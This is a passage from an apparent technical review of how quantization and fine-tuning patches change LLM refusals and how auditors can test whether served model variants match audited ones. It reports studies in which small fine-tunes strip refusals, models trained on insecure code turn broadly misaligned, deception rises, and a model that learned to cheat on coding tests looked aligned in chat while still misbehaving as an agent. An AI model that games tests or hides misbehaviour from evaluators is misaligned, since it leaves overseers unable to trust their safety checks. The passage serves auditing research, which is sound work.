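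Model size is the other gap. Kaya's models have 3 to 4 billion parameters, and Kadadekar's have at most 7 billion. The largest model in Ferrara's study has 31 billion, and the largest in Red Hat's accuracy tests has 405 billion. Extrapolating to larger models is risky because the hints conflict. Red Hat found that quantization changed the text generated by the larger models it tested less, but Hua and colleagues found no such advantage for larger models in the range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

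Results for small models may also transfer poorly to large ones because developers train some large models to work at 4 bits. Kaya's study doesn't cover models trained this way, such as the OpenAI and Moonshot AI models in the first section.

None of these studies measures how much refusals change when a developer audits a large model in bf16 but serves it in FP8. A useful first test would be to run both versions on jailbreak prompts that the bf16 version answers about half the time, because Kaya found the largest shift on such prompts.

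## How much can a small patch change?

A patch can be tiny by all the usual measures and still change a model's behaviour a lot. The effect depends on which direction the patch moves the weights as well as how far. Random noise mostly misses the directions that strongly affect behaviour, but training can find them within a few steps.

### Measuring the size of a patch

The simplest measure is the number of weights that changed. Another is the length, or norm, of the change. If $\Delta$ is the patched weights minus the original ones, its length is

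$$\lVert \Delta \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$$

which people often state as a fraction of the length of the original weights. The rank of a change is the smallest inner dimension with which one could write it as a product $BA$, like the low-rank adapter in the first section. One can also measure the effort behind a patch, in training examples or in computation.

These measures can disagree completely. The table shows three changes of the same length to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

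| Change | Weights changed | Length | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.41 to one weight | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Add 0.0001 to every weight | 16.8 million | 0.41 | 1 |
| Add or subtract 0.0001 at random | 16.8 million | 0.41 | almost certainly 4,096 |

Rank can also overstate how varied a change is. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) therefore uses the effective rank, which accounts for the strength of each independent part of the change. If the parts have shares $p_i$ of the total strength, the effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$. A rank-2 change with shares of 90 and 10 per cent has an effective rank of 1.4. As developers raise an adapter's nominal rank, its effective rank grows more slowly.

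A newer measure is the amount of information a patch can hold. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on random text stored up to 3.95 bits per weight. At that rate, an adapter with 131,000 numbers would hold about 65 kilobytes, though the rate for adapters may differ. This limits how much a patch can memorize, but not how much it can change the model's behavior, since a patch needs to store very little to stop a model from refusing.

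### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights and computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. It refuses a request if the result is positive and complies if it is negative. The weights are 0.2 and 0.06, and a harmful request has the inputs 1 and 10. The result is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the model refuses.

Lowering the first weight by 0.1 reduces the result to 0.7, and the model still refuses. Lowering the second weight by the same amount reduces the result to −0.2, and the model complies. The second patch has ten times the effect because that weight's input is ten times as large.

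The previous section's estimate for rounding errors also works for patches. With the sensitivities to each weight in a list $g$, the change in behaviour is about

$$g \cdot \Delta = \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \Delta \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the patch and the most sensitive direction. In the example, $g$ is just the list of inputs, (1, 10). A patch at right angles to it, such as one proportional to (10, −1), has no effect on this request at any length. In a real network the formula holds only for short patches, because the sensitivities change as the weights move.

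In the same example, training on a harmless request can change how the model responds to a harmful one. A training step changes each weight in proportion to its input in the training example. Suppose the harmless request has inputs (1, 2), and the step lowers the two weights by 0.05 and 0.1 to make the model more willing to answer it. The result for the harmless request falls by 0.25, but the result for the harmful one falls by 1.05, which is enough to make the model comply. If the harmless request had inputs (10, −1) instead, training on it would not change the result for the harmful request.

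To explain why adapters often do little damage to what a model already knows, *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) analyses the favourable case, in which the new examples are nearly at right angles to the old ones. Real training data may not be so well separated. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared how a narrow fine-tune shifted a model's activations on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The two sets of shifts had moderate or high overlap.

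### Random noise and training

In a model with billions of weights, a random change is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any particular direction. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the typical cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions as $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. For 7 billion weights this is about 0.00001, so a random patch has about one hundred-thousandth of the effect of an equally large patch in the right direction.

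Peng and colleagues added random noise to four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested each version on 80 harmful requests. The models refused about as reliably as before until the noise reached a certain level. Beyond that level, refusals disappeared almost at once, although the text remained fluent. Peng and colleagues call the region where the models still refuse the "safety basin".

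Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples moved two of these models out of the basin, and both then complied with all 80 requests. When the training data also included 100 safe examples, they complied with about 1 per cent or less, so a model can keep refusing after training on harmful data if other examples keep its weights in the basin.

The basin applies to plain harmful requests, which the original models almost always refused. Responses to jailbreak prompts were much more sensitive to noise, and some noisy versions resisted these prompts better than the original did. For LLaMA2 this result comes from only six prompts, but it agrees with the previous section, where most of the changes came from prompts near the boundary between refusal and compliance.

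Peng and colleagues don't compare how far the noise and the fine-tunes move the weights, but figures from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, allow a rough comparison. Their shortest fine-tune of Llama-2-7b-Chat took five steps on harmful data and raised the share of extremely harmful replies from 0.3 to 50 per cent. At their settings, five steps can move a weight by roughly 0.00025, or about 1 per cent of a typical weight of 0.02. Rounding to 4 bits moves weights by something like 10 per cent, and Kaya's random noise of that size had no clear average effect on compliance in two other models.

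The gap is even wider if one asks for a guarantee. According to *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 hits every weight. For noise of this kind, a standard result limits how far any patch can lower the average score $s$:

$$s_{\text{patched}} \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s_{\text{original}}) - \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

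Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a score of 0.9, the guarantee falls to 0.5 once the patch is 0.004 long, while the noise is about 260 long. A patch that moved every weight by one ten-millionth would be 0.009 long, so the bound is almost uninformative for ordinary fine-tunes. It also covers only the average over noisy copies, not the patched model itself. A proof that a patch is short would therefore be weak evidence that the model still behaves the same.

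A large enough change can alter a model's behavior even when its direction is random. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), random pushes to a model's activations had no effect at moderate strength, but one of three random directions broke many refusals when the push was longer than the activations themselves.

### Harmless training data, fewer refusals

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on popular data sets with no harmful purpose. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images. They trained each model for one pass through the data, then gave it 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. GPT-4 rated the replies, and the table shows the percentage that got the worst rating.

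| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently got through more often than others. Mixing 250 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, but using 1,000 did not reduce it further.

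The problem persists in newer work. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that as few as 100 harmless examples could raise the share of harmful requests that a model answered from near zero to as much as 85.7 per cent. Its accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent. An auditor who tested only the patched model's general ability would notice some damage, but could not tell how much its refusals had weakened.

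Removing the few training examples that conflict most with refusal probably would not prevent this. Guo and colleagues compared examples with the most conflict, examples with the least conflict, and examples chosen at random. All three sets did comparable damage.

Their own explanation is that refusal depends on a few very sensitive directions. For each harmful request, they computed the gradient $g$ of the log-probability of a refusal, which shows how that probability responds to each weight. The sensitivity to a step in direction $v$ is the average of $(g \cdot v)^2$ over the requests. Among the 64 most sensitive directions in each part of the network, the top one accounted for 49 per cent of the total sensitivity for refusals and 27 per cent for science questions. After the harmless fine-tune, the top sensitivity for refusals in one part of the final layer was 11.2 times as high as before,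 compared with 1.2 times for science questions.

The concentration fits the two-weight example well. The increase is harder to interpret, because it may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. For a single token with probability $p$, the log-probability changes by about $1-p$ for each unit added to the token's logit. A model with a 50 per cent chance of refusing therefore has a gradient fifty times as large as one with a 99 per cent chance. Guo and colleagues do have separate evidence that the final layers matter. When they swapped activations between the original and the fine-tuned model, the last layer had the most influence on whether the model refused.

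The damage also does not seem to be confined to one direction that a developer could avoid. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that removing the internal direction that mediates refusal cut refusals from over 90 per cent to 6 per cent or less, while removing a random direction changed nothing. But the component of fine-tuning updates along this direction was only 2.1 to 2.5 times as large as along a random one, so most of each update lay in other directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) notes that in earlier work, freezing the weights that seemed responsible for safety did not keep models safe during fine-tuning.

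The size of the effect is also hard to predict. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that safety results varied surprisingly when they made trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Guo and colleagues' 85.7 per cent is the worst case among several models and data sets. The model they analysed most closely had also received its safety training from a research data set, and such training may be easier to undo than a commercial developer's. By contrast, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that Rim and colleagues (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning raised harmful response rates by only 6.5 per cent.

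### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including some about killing humans or taking over the world. They called this "emergent misalignment". The often-quoted 20 per cent rate of such answers comes from eight questions that they selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

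Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. For each model, they trained one adapter on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the two on 240 unfinished sentences about topics such as violence and power. GPT-4o again became more misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest, did so in both runs. Three others did so in one run.

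Some of the negative results may be weaker than they look. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.1-70B shifted by 0.99 points in its first run and counted as unaffected, while Qwen3-235B shifted by 1.02 and counted as misaligned. The comparison with secure code also misses any harm that both adapters caused. That comparison makes sense for studying insecure code, but an auditor needs to compare the patched model with the original.

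Misalignment usually appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided significant misalignment while preserving at least 90 per cent of what the model learned about the task. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore have nearly the same skill at the task but behave very differently outside it.

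Other training data can produce stronger effects with smaller patches. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports broad misalignment from a single rank-1 adapter, and in a model with only half a billion parameters. Their summary of the work, of the same title, gives a misalignment rate of 40 per cent with three new data sets, compared with 6 per cent before. All nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested were affected, though the effect was much weaker in Gemma. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Dickson, 2026) reports a rate of only 0.68 per cent in nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code, against 0.07 per cent without fine-tuning. The content of the training data seems to matter more than the rank of the adapter.

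The apparent purpose of the data may matter too. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, the same insecure code had little effect when the prompts asked for it as teaching material. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Dickson found this version also raised misalignment significantly.

Fine-tuning can change recent models' behaviour too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on eight kinds of behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and found the smallest overall shifts in the two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. Deception increased in all eight models, but it was already common before fine-tuning, at 46 to 70 per cent.

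A test of refusals can miss emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B with rank-1 and rank-32 adapters, but saw no strong sign of it on StrongReject, a standard set of harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions but answered harmful ones largely as before.

### One weight out of billions

The smallest possible patch changes one weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a weight that Llama-7B needs to function. When they set it to zero, average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70 to 35 per cent, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. When they kept it and set 7,000 other large weights to zero, including some that were larger, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

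As in the two-weight example, this weight matters because it multiplies an unusually large input, which produces an enormous activation that persists through the rest of the network. Restoring that activation by hand brought accuracy back to 50 per cent, so losing it explains much of the damage but not all.

Some models have no such weight, or at least none that is easy to find. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by removing weights at the positions Yu and colleagues published. In five others, they removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for critical weights in several mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and found them only in Qwen3-MoE.

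Multiple-choice tests can understate this kind of damage. For OLMo-7B, removing the critical weights raised perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, yet accuracy on a science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. A model that can no longer write a sentence may still give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones.

Subramanian and colleagues also trained small sets of weights in OLMo-1B, whose accuracy on the same test was 60.7 per cent. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights raised it to 64.2 per cent, but training the 4,096 largest weights reduced it to 26.3 per cent, about the same as guessing.

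### Patches with few side effects

Many patches do roughly what their makers intend and little else. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* cites three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which low-rank adapters caused little loss on earlier tasks, even after a lot of training. Most of the open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment showed no consistent emergent misalignment, even though they were trained on deliberately bad data.

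This is encouraging for the house-style adapter in the running example, but a model that keeps its skill at earlier tasks doesn't necessarily keep its refusals. Guo and colleagues found that adapters preserved refusals better than full fine-tuning when training data was limited, but that the advantage shrank as the data grew. So even if the customer's first adapter is harmless, a later one trained on more examples of the same style may not be.

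Damage to refusals can also be easy to repair. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, and starting each reply with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without changing any weights. The fine-tuned model could apparently still recognize harmful requests but no longer reliably refused them.

But a repair may work only on the kind of prompt it targets. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A repair can also seem faster than it is. Rao and colleagues found that a misaligned model seemed to recover after just 40 examples of good financial advice, but those examples were much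 longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared.

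## How do you test whether two variants behave alike?

The choice of test depends mainly on what the tester can access. In the running example, a customer of the hosting company can only send prompts and read the replies. Someone who can also set the server's random seed can check each reply much more closely. The developer has both the audited bf16 checkpoint and the 4-bit build, and can run them side by side on the same prompts.

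### Comparing samples of text

Gao and colleagues designed Model Equality Testing for people in the customer's position. It tests whether two versions meet the earlier definition, $P = Q$, which requires them to have the same distribution of replies to a fixed set of prompts. The tester collects many replies from both the online service and a trusted copy of the model, using the same decoding settings. The main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia text, with about ten replies per prompt from each version and a limit of 50 tokens per reply.

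The tester then needs a kernel, which here means a measure of how alike two replies are (not a low-level program for a chip). The kernel that worked best counts the positions where two replies to the same prompt have the same token.

If two versions differ, replies from the same version should resemble each other more than replies from different versions do. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures this:

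$$\text{MMD} = \bar k_{PP} + \bar k_{QQ} - 2\,\bar k_{PQ}$$

Here $\bar k_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two replies from $P$, $\bar k_{QQ}$ is the same for $Q$, and $\bar k_{PQ}$ is the average similarity between a reply from $P$ and one from $Q$.

Suppose $P$ replies "I can not help" and "I can not assist", while $Q$ replies "Sure I can help" and "Sure I can assist". Within each version, the two replies match in three positions out of four, a similarity of 0.75. Across versions, only the last word can match, and it does in half of the pairs, so the average similarity is 0.125. The MMD is 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.125 = 1.25.

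To check whether such a value could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the labels. If the versions were the same, it wouldn't matter which replies came from which. A program reassigns the replies to two groups at random, recomputes the MMD, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original. The four replies above can form two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value is 1/3 even though 1.25 is the largest of the three values. With hundreds of replies, the p-value can be far smaller. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues instead repeatedly drew both groups from the trusted copy, which takes more samples but can make the test more sensitive.

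The kernel compares each position separately, so it misses some differences. Suppose $P$ answers "yes please" or "no thanks" equally often, while $Q$ answers "yes thanks" or "no please" equally often. Each word is equally common in its position in both versions, so the true MMD is zero and no number of samples will reveal the difference. A kernel that checks only whether two whole replies are identical would eventually detect any difference, but it needs far more samples because long replies are hardly ever identical.

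### How often do these tests catch a quantized model?

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. With ten replies per prompt, the median power across several kinds of alteration was 77.4 per cent, but power varied greatly between models.

| Model | Power against 4-bit (NF4) | Power against INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% |
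| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| OLMo 7B | 99% | 36% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% |

When both groups came from the same unaltered model, the test raised a false alarm 4 to 7 per cent of the time, so the results for INT8 builds of Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B are hardly better than chance. Fine-tuning was easier to detect. The test flagged Llama-3 8B more than half the time after 42 training steps on code, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

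In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 online endpoints from nine companies, each advertised as serving one of four Llama models. The test flagged 11 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's, as behaving differently from Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. These results are now out of date because providers often change their software.

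Together AI's endpoints passed every test, even though the company was one of only two providers that had disclosed changes likely to affect the output, in its case quantization. (The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the test's inventors, co-founded Together AI.) A pass doesn't show whether the quantized models were extremely close to the originals or the test wasn't sensitive enough to detect the difference.

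*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that makes better use of each reply. For each prompt, it requests only one reply from the online service but generates many from a local copy of the model. It scores every reply by how unexpected its tokens are to the local copy, averaging the logarithm of each token's rank in that copy's list of likely next tokens. If the two models are the same, the online reply's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores, so over many prompts its position should be evenly spread from lowest to highest. If the online replies bunch up near the unexpected end, the service is probably running a different model.

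Zhu and colleagues report that their test had higher power than the MMD test in every setting they tried, given the same number of online requests. In their lead example, the MMD test detected a 4-bit build of Gemma-2 9B only 12 per cent of the time. The comparison leaves out the work of generating the local replies, typically 100 per prompt. Their test also pools the ranks from all prompts, so if the variant's replies were too unexpected on some prompts and too predictable on others, the two effects could cancel out.

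INT8 builds remain hard to detect with any method that uses only text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 10,000 replies per version to distinguish four models from their FP8 and INT8 builds. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. When they repeated the MMD test, its power against INT8 builds of smaller models stayed below 20 per cent. A provider can make a substitution even harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests.

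### Replaying a reply with the same seed

Sampling causes much of the difficulty, because two runs of the same model produce different text. A tester who knows the random seed can remove most of this variation. Rounding differences remain, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to allow for them.

The method relies on how common serving programs, including vLLM, sample a token. The program draws a random number $g_i$ for each token from a particular distribution, multiplies it by the temperature $T$ (the setting that controls how random the output is), adds it to the logit $z_i$, and picks the token with the highest total. This gives each token exactly the probability it should have. Because the seed fixes the random numbers, a tester with a trusted copy can recompute every total. If the provider returned token $t$, its score is

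$$\delta = \max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_t + T g_t)$$

The score is zero if the trusted copy would have picked the same token. Suppose "Sorry" has a total of 5.30 in the re-run and "Sure" has 5.29, but the provider returned "Sure". The score is 0.01, and a different chip could easily cause that. If "Sure" had a total of 3.30 instead, the score would be 2, which is much harder to explain by rounding.

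The trusted copy reads the provider's reply in one pass, rather than writing its own, and scores each token given the provider's preceding tokens, so a single changed token doesn't spoil the comparison of everything after it. Chen found that reading a finished text in one pass can change which token ranks highest. This does little harm here, because the tester calibrates the method by scoring honest replies in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues generated such replies on two types of GPU, with the model on one chip or split across four, and used the scores as a noise floor. They then averaged the scores over a batch of tokens and checked whether quantized models stood out.

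The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The AUC is the chance that a random batch from the altered model scores higher than a random honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The strict AUC uses the same scale but counts only thresholds that flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches.

| Tokens in batch | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, strict AUC | FP8 cache, AUC | FP8 cache, strict AUC |
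|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.867 | 0.607 | 0.695 | 0.518 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper's main claim is that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization. A sample of 1,000 is safer if the tester needs a low false-alarm rate, and that is still only a few replies. Subtler changes take more tokens to detect because most tokens match anyway. Over 98 per cent of an honest provider's tokens match the trusted copy's, and often over 95 per cent match even when something minor is wrong.

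The noise floor depends on which set-ups the tester accepts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the unquantized Qwen3-30B-A3B in Hugging Face's Transformers library instead of vLLM, its average score was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit build in vLLM. They left this run out of the honest pool because they thought users should decide whether to accept such a difference. Their choice is defensible, since the gap may come from a real difference between the two programs, like the missing attention step that Zhan and colleagues found in vLLM. But if they had included the run, the average score would no longer have separated the 4-bit build from honest runs. The two smaller models showed no such gap.

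This kind of replay requires the provider to accept a seed with each request and use a sampling procedure that the tester can copy. No seed is needed at temperature zero. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used greedy decoding to check five public Llama 3.1 8B services. Groq's scores fell between those of the researchers' own bf16 run and a run with an FP8 cache, and Silicon Flow's were close to FP8, as advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that something differs from the reference, but not that anyone quantized the weights.

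Simpler checks are less reliable. Cai and colleagues compared greedy replies from online services with those from their own machines on 100 prompts, and none matched exactly. Token probabilities carry more information than text, but they also varied between GPU types and software versions. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers the team surveyed didn't return token probabilities, and the others returned them for at most the top 20 tokens.

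A provider that cooperates fully can make the check much faster by sending a compressed record of the model's activations with each reply. With these records, Karvonen and colleagues separated the 4-bit build of Qwen3-30B-A3B perfectly after four tokens. The activations show that the right model processed the text, but not that it generated the tokens, so the seed is still useful for checking that.

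Replay checks only whether the provider ran the agreed computation. In the running example, if the bf16 checkpoint were the reference, replay would flag the 4-bit build immediately, but the host already knows that build is different. A more useful check would take the approved 4-bit build as the reference and test whether the move to a new chip changed anything beyond rounding. Replay can't help much with the customer's adapter, because the adapter is supposed to change the text.

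### Running both versions on the same prompts

An auditor who wants to know whether refusals changed should measure them directly, most efficiently by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the outcomes prompt by prompt. The table shows two hypothetical comparisons on 500 harmful prompts.

| Outcome | Comparison A | Comparison B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions comply | 75 | 75 |
| Only the reference model complies | 25 | 15 |
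| Only the variant complies | 25 | 35 |
| Neither complies | 375 | 375 |
| Churn | 10% | 10% |
| Shift in compliance | 0 | +4 points |

Churn is 10 per cent in both comparisons. In A, the changes cancel out and both versions comply with 20 per cent of the prompts. In B, compliance rises from 18 to 22 per cent.

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, the prompts on which the two models' outcomes differ. If the variant were no more or less compliant than the reference model overall, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In B, the split is 15 to 35, and 50 coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven about 0.7 per cent of the time. In A, the split is even. The same happened in a real comparison, Kaya's forced-start result for Llama-3.2-3B, where the 104 discordant pairs split evenly.

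Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. With $g$ and $l$ again standing for the shares of prompts that gain and lose the behaviour, the standard error of the shift over $n$ prompts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(g + l) - (g - l)^2}{n}}$$

For A, this is 1.4 points. With 500 different prompts for each version, it would have been 2.5 points, and the auditor would have needed about three times as many prompts to match the paired precision.

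The comparison is only fair if both versions receive the same input. This doesn't always happen, as the older templates at Cerebras and DeepInfra show. When comparing two programs, Kaya sent the prompts to both as lists of token numbers and confirmed that the server had processed the right number of tokens.

In a null comparison, the tester makes a change they presume to be harmless, to see how much difference to expect when nothing important has changed. Kaya used an 8-bit build, and its churn of up to 10 per cent with no significant shift is a useful noise floor. Generating 100 replies a second time from the same 16-bit weights gave identical text in both models checked, so the machine itself added nothing to that churn. A tester could also use a different GPU or a new version of the serving program as the null.

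A variant presumed harmless can still behave differently from its original. One 8-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, made with llama.cpp, complied with jailbreaks 2.8 percentage points less often than the original. The difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, but it is a reason to use more than one null hypothesis. If a 4-bit build's shift is significant and an 8-bit build's is not, that doesn't show that the 4-bit build is worse. The shifts might be 3.1 and 2.9 points, on either side of the significance threshold, so the tester should compare the two builds directly.

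A changed verdict may only mean that the model was already undecided about that prompt, so it helps to generate several replies to each prompt. Kaya sampled three replies per prompt from each version and measured how much the verdicts varied. For Llama-3.2-3B, the 4-bit build was not detectably less consistent than the original. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average variance rose from 0.075 to 0.103, so quantization also made this model's response to a given prompt less predictable.

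### Checking the automatic judge

Few auditors can read thousands of replies, so another language model usually does the judging. Its mistakes tend to make two versions look more alike than they are. If the judge recognises a share $s$ of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, and does so equally for both versions, then

$$\text{measured shift} = (s - f) \times \text{true shift}$$

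Kaya's labels for Qwen2.5-3B imply that the judge recognised about half of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the others. It would therefore measure a true shift of 10 points as roughly 4.5. An auditor who had decided to accept any shift under 5 points would approve the build.

Human labels can correct for this even if they cover only some of the prompts. Kaya labelled all 101 of the 562 prompts on which the judge had given the two builds of Qwen2.5-3B different verdicts. Kaya also labelled 25 of the 68 prompts where the judge found both replies harmful, and 25 of the 393 where it found neither harmful. Kaya labelled blind, with the two replies in random order. Each label is weighted by the number of prompts it represents, so each one from the group of 393 counts for almost 16 prompts. Changing even one of those labels can move the estimate noticeably, which helps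 to explain why the interval from the human labels was so wide.

Kaya had also set a minimum level of agreement beforehand. Two of the three models fell below it, so the human labels took priority over the judge's for forced starts. A tester who sets such a rule after seeing the results could choose whichever labels look better.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

McNemar's test and Model Equality Testing both assume that the versions are equal and reject that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong. A failure to reject may only mean that the test was too small to detect a difference, though people often treat it as proof of equality. The MMD test, for example, fails 88 per cent of the time to flag a 4-bit build of Gemma-2 9B. A developer who wants to report "no significant difference" can make that result more likely by testing fewer prompts.

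A very large test has the opposite problem. For a small shift, the ratio of the shift to its standard error is roughly

$$\frac{|\text{shift}|\,\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\text{churn}}}$$

which grows without limit as $n$ increases, however small the shift is. With a shift of half a point and 10 per cent churn, a test on 500 prompts finds a significant difference about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more than the false-alarm rate. With 50,000 prompts it does so about 94 per cent of the time. The variant is the same in both cases.

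Tests that compare whole distributions reject equality even sooner, because almost any rounding changes some probability slightly. With enough samples, nearly every quantized build would fail a test of exact equality. Some of the tests that Gao and colleagues tried could reliably distinguish the 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the same model when given enough samples. Hardly anyone considers these different models. In the audit of online services, Gao and colleagues therefore flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both versions. This works when the tester can list every acceptable version in advance.

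An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the shift is at least as large as some equivalence margin. The versions count as equivalent only if the data rule this out. The tester runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out an increase that large and one to rule out a decrease that large. If each has a 5 per cent error rate, this amounts to checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the shift lies inside the margin. Kaya used a margin of 5 points in either direction. With that margin, a test for a difference and a test for equivalence can give any combination of results.

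| Comparison | Shift and 90% interval | Test of equality | Test of equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, forced start, judge's labels | 0.0 (−3.0 to +3.0) | No difference found | Equivalent |
| Llama-3.2-3B, forced start, human labels | +0.7 (−9.1 to +10.7) | No difference found | Not shown |
| Imaginary build, 50,000 prompts, 10% churn | +0.5 (+0.3 to +0.7) | Different | Equivalent |
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start, judge's labels | +6.2 (about +3.3 to +9.1) | Different | Not shown |

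The imaginary build differs from its original, but by too little to matter under this margin. The row with the human labels is the dangerous one, because that build would seem to pass a test of equality alone even though its compliance might have risen by 10 points. "Not shown" means that the auditor needs more data or a better build, not that the build is unsafe. Testing fewer prompts no longer helps the developer, because it widens the interval and makes equivalence harder to show.

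Comparison A in the earlier table would also pass with a margin of 5 points, but not with one of 2, because its 90 per cent interval extends about 2.3 points either side of zero. It can pass despite 10 per cent churn because the margin applies to the rate. An auditor who cares which prompts changed needs to set a separate limit on churn.

In principle, the same approach works for the MMD or for replay scores, but a margin in percentage points of refusals is easier to defend, because an MMD of 0.01 has no obvious meaning for a user. When Gao and colleagues compared services on coding problems, differences in MMD explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much the services' accuracy differed.

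### What the prompts leave out

An equivalence result applies to the behaviour measured and the kind of prompts used. Three of the 11 endpoints that Gao and colleagues flagged passed on the Wikipedia prompts and failed only on coding problems or general instructions. The researchers used these extra prompts for only two of the four models, so they may have missed other endpoints that would fail.

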